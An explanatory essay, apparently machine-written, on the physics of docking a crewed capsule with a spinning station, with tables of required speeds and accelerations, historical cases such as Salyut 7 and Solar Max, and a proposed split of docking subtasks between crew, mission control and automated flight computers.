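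Designers should test at least two different allocations. *Incorporating a 'ladder of trust' into dynamic Allocation of Function* (2024) cites a review by Roth and colleagues, who concluded that allocation basically means exploring trade-offs between alternatives. Nobody has tested the eight steps together, and Price and Pulliam found no proven method among the earlier ones. The procedure still depends on judgement, but it requires the designer to write down the reason for each choice so that others can check it.

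### What a spinning port demands

Suppose a 12-tonne capsule with two people on board is slowly losing air. The nearest refuge is a much heavier station that has lost control of its attitude. The station turns steadily about one axis, and its docking port is 5 m from that axis.

If the port is at distance *r* from the axis and the station turns at *ω* radians per second, the port moves at this speed:

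*v = ωr*

The capsule has to match that speed, but its direction keeps changing. To follow the port around its circle, the capsule must also accelerate towards the axis the whole time:

*a = ω²r*

One turn a minute is about 0.105 radians per second. The table gives the results at three spin rates, with two measures of how precise the flying must be: how soon the port moves 10 cm out of line if the thrusters stop, and the largest speed error that stays within the docking standard's sideways limit of 0.04 m/s.

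| | 0.1 turns a minute | 1 turn a minute | 10 turns a minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of the port | 0.052 m/s | 0.52 m/s | 5.2 m/s |
| Acceleration needed | 0.00055 m/s² | 0.055 m/s² | 5.5 m/s² |
| Time to move 10 cm out of line | 19 s | 1.9 s | 0.19 s |
| Largest speed error | 76% | 8% | 0.8% |

Spinning ten times as fast makes the port move ten times as fast, but the acceleration needed is 100 times as great.

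Real spacecraft are near their limits at one turn a minute. ATV weighed about 20 tonnes and had attitude thrusters of 220 N each. Four of them pushing the same way would have accelerated it at 0.044 m/s², slightly too little to follow the port. SpaceX's Crew Dragon weighs about 12 tonnes, and four of its 400 N manoeuvring thrusters would give 0.13 m/s², which is enough. If the designer keeps half of that for corrections, the capsule could follow a port 5 m off the axis at up to about 1.1 turns a minute.

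At ten turns a minute, the capsule would need about 66,000 N of thrust, the output of some 165 of these thrusters. Dragon's escape engines are powerful enough, but engineers designed them to pull the capsule away from a failing rocket, not to hold it within 10 cm of a moving port. If the capsule did dock, the joint would have to hold it with the same force, roughly the weight of a 6.7-tonne truck on Earth.

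The direction of the port also affects the acceleration needed, because the capsule turns with the station and the acceleration depends on how far the capsule's centre of mass is from the axis. The figures in the table apply if the port faces parallel to the axis, which puts the capsule's centre of mass on the same 5 m circle. If the port faces outwards and the centre of mass is 5.4 m behind the capsule's docking ring, as in the docking standard's design case, the circle has a radius of 10.4 m. At one turn a minute the capsule then needs 0.11 m/s², which is almost all that four Dragon thrusters can provide.

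A port on the axis is much easier to reach. If it faces along the axis, the capsule can approach in a straight line while rolling at the same rate as the station. It needs no sideways acceleration, but it still has to match the roll to within 0.2° per second. That is about 3% of the station's roll rate at one turn a minute (6° per second) and 0.3% at ten (60° per second). At the faster rate, the port must also be within 4 cm of the axis, or it will circle faster than the sideways speed limit.

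Unfortunately, a long station is unlikely to keep spinning this way. It loses energy as fuel sloshes and the structure flexes, and gradually settles into turning end over end. Ports at its ends then face outwards and travel around the largest circle. A station that turns about several axes at once is even harder to dock with, because its port doesn't follow a circle and may not repeat its path.

### Dockings with rotating targets

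In June 1985, Vladimir Dzhanibekov docked by hand with Salyut 7, an empty Soviet station that had lost power and could no longer control its attitude. Ground controllers guided his Soyuz close to the station, and the crew then measured the range with a hand-held laser. Accounts describe him matching the station's slow rotation before docking. The flight shows only that an expert can dock by hand when the target turns slowly.

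An attempt to catch a rotating satellite in April 1984 went less well. The Space Shuttle astronaut George Nelson flew to Solar Max, a damaged science satellite, in a jet-propelled backpack. He matched its slow rotation, but his capture device would not latch. He then grabbed a solar panel, which made the satellite tumble. Controllers on the ground slowed and steadied it using its own magnetic coils, and two days later the crew caught it with the Shuttle's robotic arm. Matching the satellite's motion was therefore not enough to capture it, and the failed attempt made the next one harder.

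In 2021, researchers tested automatic approaches to a tumbling target inside the International Space Station, using two Astrobees, cube-shaped robots about 30 cm wide. One robot tumbled while the other had to estimate the tumbling robot's motion, plan a path and move to a point that turned with that robot. The tests covered most of the steps a capsule would need, but the robots were small and could bump into things without much harm.

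Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues' learned controller caught a cube that could spin at more than two turns a minute, but only in simulation, and no point on the cube was more than about 22 cm from its centre. The moving target in NASA's Orion tests swayed but did not make full turns. None of this evidence shows that a crewed spacecraft can dock with a port 5 m from the spin axis of a target turning once a minute.

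### Assigning the subtasks at one turn a minute

The capsule's two crew members must divide six subtasks between themselves and its computers: estimating the station's spin, deciding whether to attempt docking, planning the approach, matching the station's motion, capturing the station, and aborting if necessary. For now, we assume that both crew members are healthy and wearing pressure suits, and that the station turns once a minute about a single axis.

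People can estimate the spin rate well. An astronaut who times five turns with a stopwatch and is off by one second has an error of about 0.3%. Finding the exact direction of the axis and predicting where the port will be at a given moment are harder. The computer should therefore make the full estimate from its cameras and laser, while the crew check the rate with the stopwatch. If the two rates differ, or if the station doesn't look the same after each turn, the capsule should stay away while the crew and computer keep observing.

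A pilot who only reacts to the port's movement cannot match it closely enough to dock. In the crossover model, a pilot with a delay of 0.3 s who corrects as hard as possible without causing oscillation would trail the port by about 40 cm, four times the docking standard's limit. Because the port moves in a regular circle, the pilot could reduce this error by anticipating the motion. A control aid could reduce it further by supplying the steady acceleration towards the axis and turning the capsule with the station. The port would then appear almost still in the camera, and the pilot would need to make only small corrections, much as in the NASA simulators.

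Step 3 therefore does not rule out having a pilot make the final corrections. However, the pilot could not replace the aid if it failed, because the port would be 10 cm out of line within two seconds. Until simulator tests show that the pilot's corrections improve the docking, it is safer to let the computer do all the steering, with a second computer as backup.

The crew must also approve the approach earlier than in an ordinary docking, before the computer starts to match the port's motion. Unlike an ATV at a hold point, a capsule already following the port has to keep firing its thrusters, and ten minutes of this would use roughly 130 kg of propellant. The crew should approve the approach from further out, on a line extending from the station's spin axis, which is the best place to wait because the capsule can stay almost still there while they watch the port go round.

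The crew's veto remains useful for part of the final approach. If the capsule closes the last 5 m at 0.05 m/s, the crew need 35 seconds to respond and the capsule needs five seconds to stop, they can prevent contact if they begin responding when it is at least about 2 m from the port. But they can't respond in time to a fault in matching the spacecraft's tumbling motion, so the capsule needs run time assurance that can start an escape by itself.

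An escape can be fairly simple, because if the thrusters stop, the capsule leaves its circular path and drifts off in a straight line at 0.52 m/s. This works only if no solar panel or other part of the station swings through that line, so the computer must choose an approach with a clear way out. The crew can check it on a model of the station before approving it. A thruster that sticks on, as on Gemini 8, is more dangerous than one that stops, so each thruster needs its own shut-off.

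| Subtask | Executor | Overseer | Trigger | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate the spin | Computer, with cameras and laser | Crew, with a stopwatch and a window | Starts automatically at a safe distance | Keep watching, or use tracking from the ground |
| Choose whether to try | Crew | Mission control | Estimate is steady, and thrust, fuel and escape path are adequate | Stay away, or return to Earth |
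| Plan the approach | Computer | Crew and mission control, who check its limits | Crew decide to try | Wait and plan again |
| Match the motion | Computer | Crew, who watch whether the port stays still on screen | Crew's "GO" from the waiting point | Second computer, or drift away |
| Capture | Computer and docking mechanism | Crew, with a usable veto until about 2 m | Speeds, angles and offset are within limits | Release any latches and back away |
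| Abort | Computer, or separate abort hardware | Crew, who confirm that the capsule is moving clear | Crew's button or the safety monitor, whichever acts first | Cut the thrusters and drift along the clear path |

The crew decide whether to try, because the choice depends on how long their air will last and how much risk they accept. Mission control oversees that decision, since people on the ground can repeat the calculations and are not short of oxygen. The crew need to know beforehand whether they may go ahead alone if the radio link fails.

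This allocation gives the crew little physical control, but they can do each of their tasks with the time and evidence available. To test it, designers would put both astronauts in a simulator with realistic alarms and simulate failures, including those of the spin estimate, a thruster and the radio. They should also try a version in which the pilot makes the final corrections. If the crew often miss a bad estimate because they are busy with the air leak, mission control should take over checking the estimate.

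### When the spin rate or the crew's condition changes

At a tenth of a turn a minute, the station turns slowly enough for a person to follow. In the same model, a pilot who chased the port would trail it by about 4 cm. If thrust were lost, the pilot would have 19 seconds before the port moved 10 cm out of line. A healthy, trained pilot with a good range display could therefore fly the docking or take over if the computer failed. The table shows how the choice for a port 5 m off the axis changes with the crew's condition.

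| Spin rate | Healthy crew | Awake but confused or short of oxygen | Unconscious |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 turns a minute | Pilot or computer flies, and each can back up the other | Computer flies, and mission control approves | Computer docks only if someone on the station can help |
| 1 turn a minute | Computer flies, and the crew approve and can abort | Computer flies within limits agreed earlier, and mission control approves | Computer returns to Earth if it can, and docks only as a last resort |
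| 10 turns a minute | Nobody tries | Nobody tries | Nobody tries |

A crew running short of oxygen may soon be unable to judge what they are approving, so they should give permission early, as Aegis crews do. For example, they could permit docking at tumbling rates of up to one turn a minute and order a return to Earth at faster rates.

Docking may not help an unconscious crew, because someone has to check the seal, equalise the pressure and open the hatch. If the station is empty, the crew would remain in a leaking capsule attached to a spinning station. An automatic return to Earth would take them to people who could treat them, if the air lasts until landing.

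If the station is spinning at ten turns a minute, changing who or what flies the capsule makes no difference, because neither a pilot nor a computer can get more thrust from the same thrusters. The crew would have to find a port on the spin axis, wait for someone to slow the station, or go elsewhere. Even at lower spin rates, nobody should try to dock if the capsule lacks the fuel for both an approach and an escape, if no escape path is clear, or if the station's motion is still unpredictable.

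A crew with no other refuge might reasonably accept a risk that would be unacceptable on a normal flight. Suppose a crew of two has a 10% chance of surviving if they stay away and a 70% chance of docking successfully if they try. Suppose also that a failed docking would kill both of them and have a 20% chance of killing three people on the station. Staying away would then cause 1.8 deaths on average, against about 0.8 for an attempt, so trying is the better choice. If the station is spinning too fast to dock with, an attempt would cause 2.6 deaths on average, and the crew should stay away even though they will probably die.
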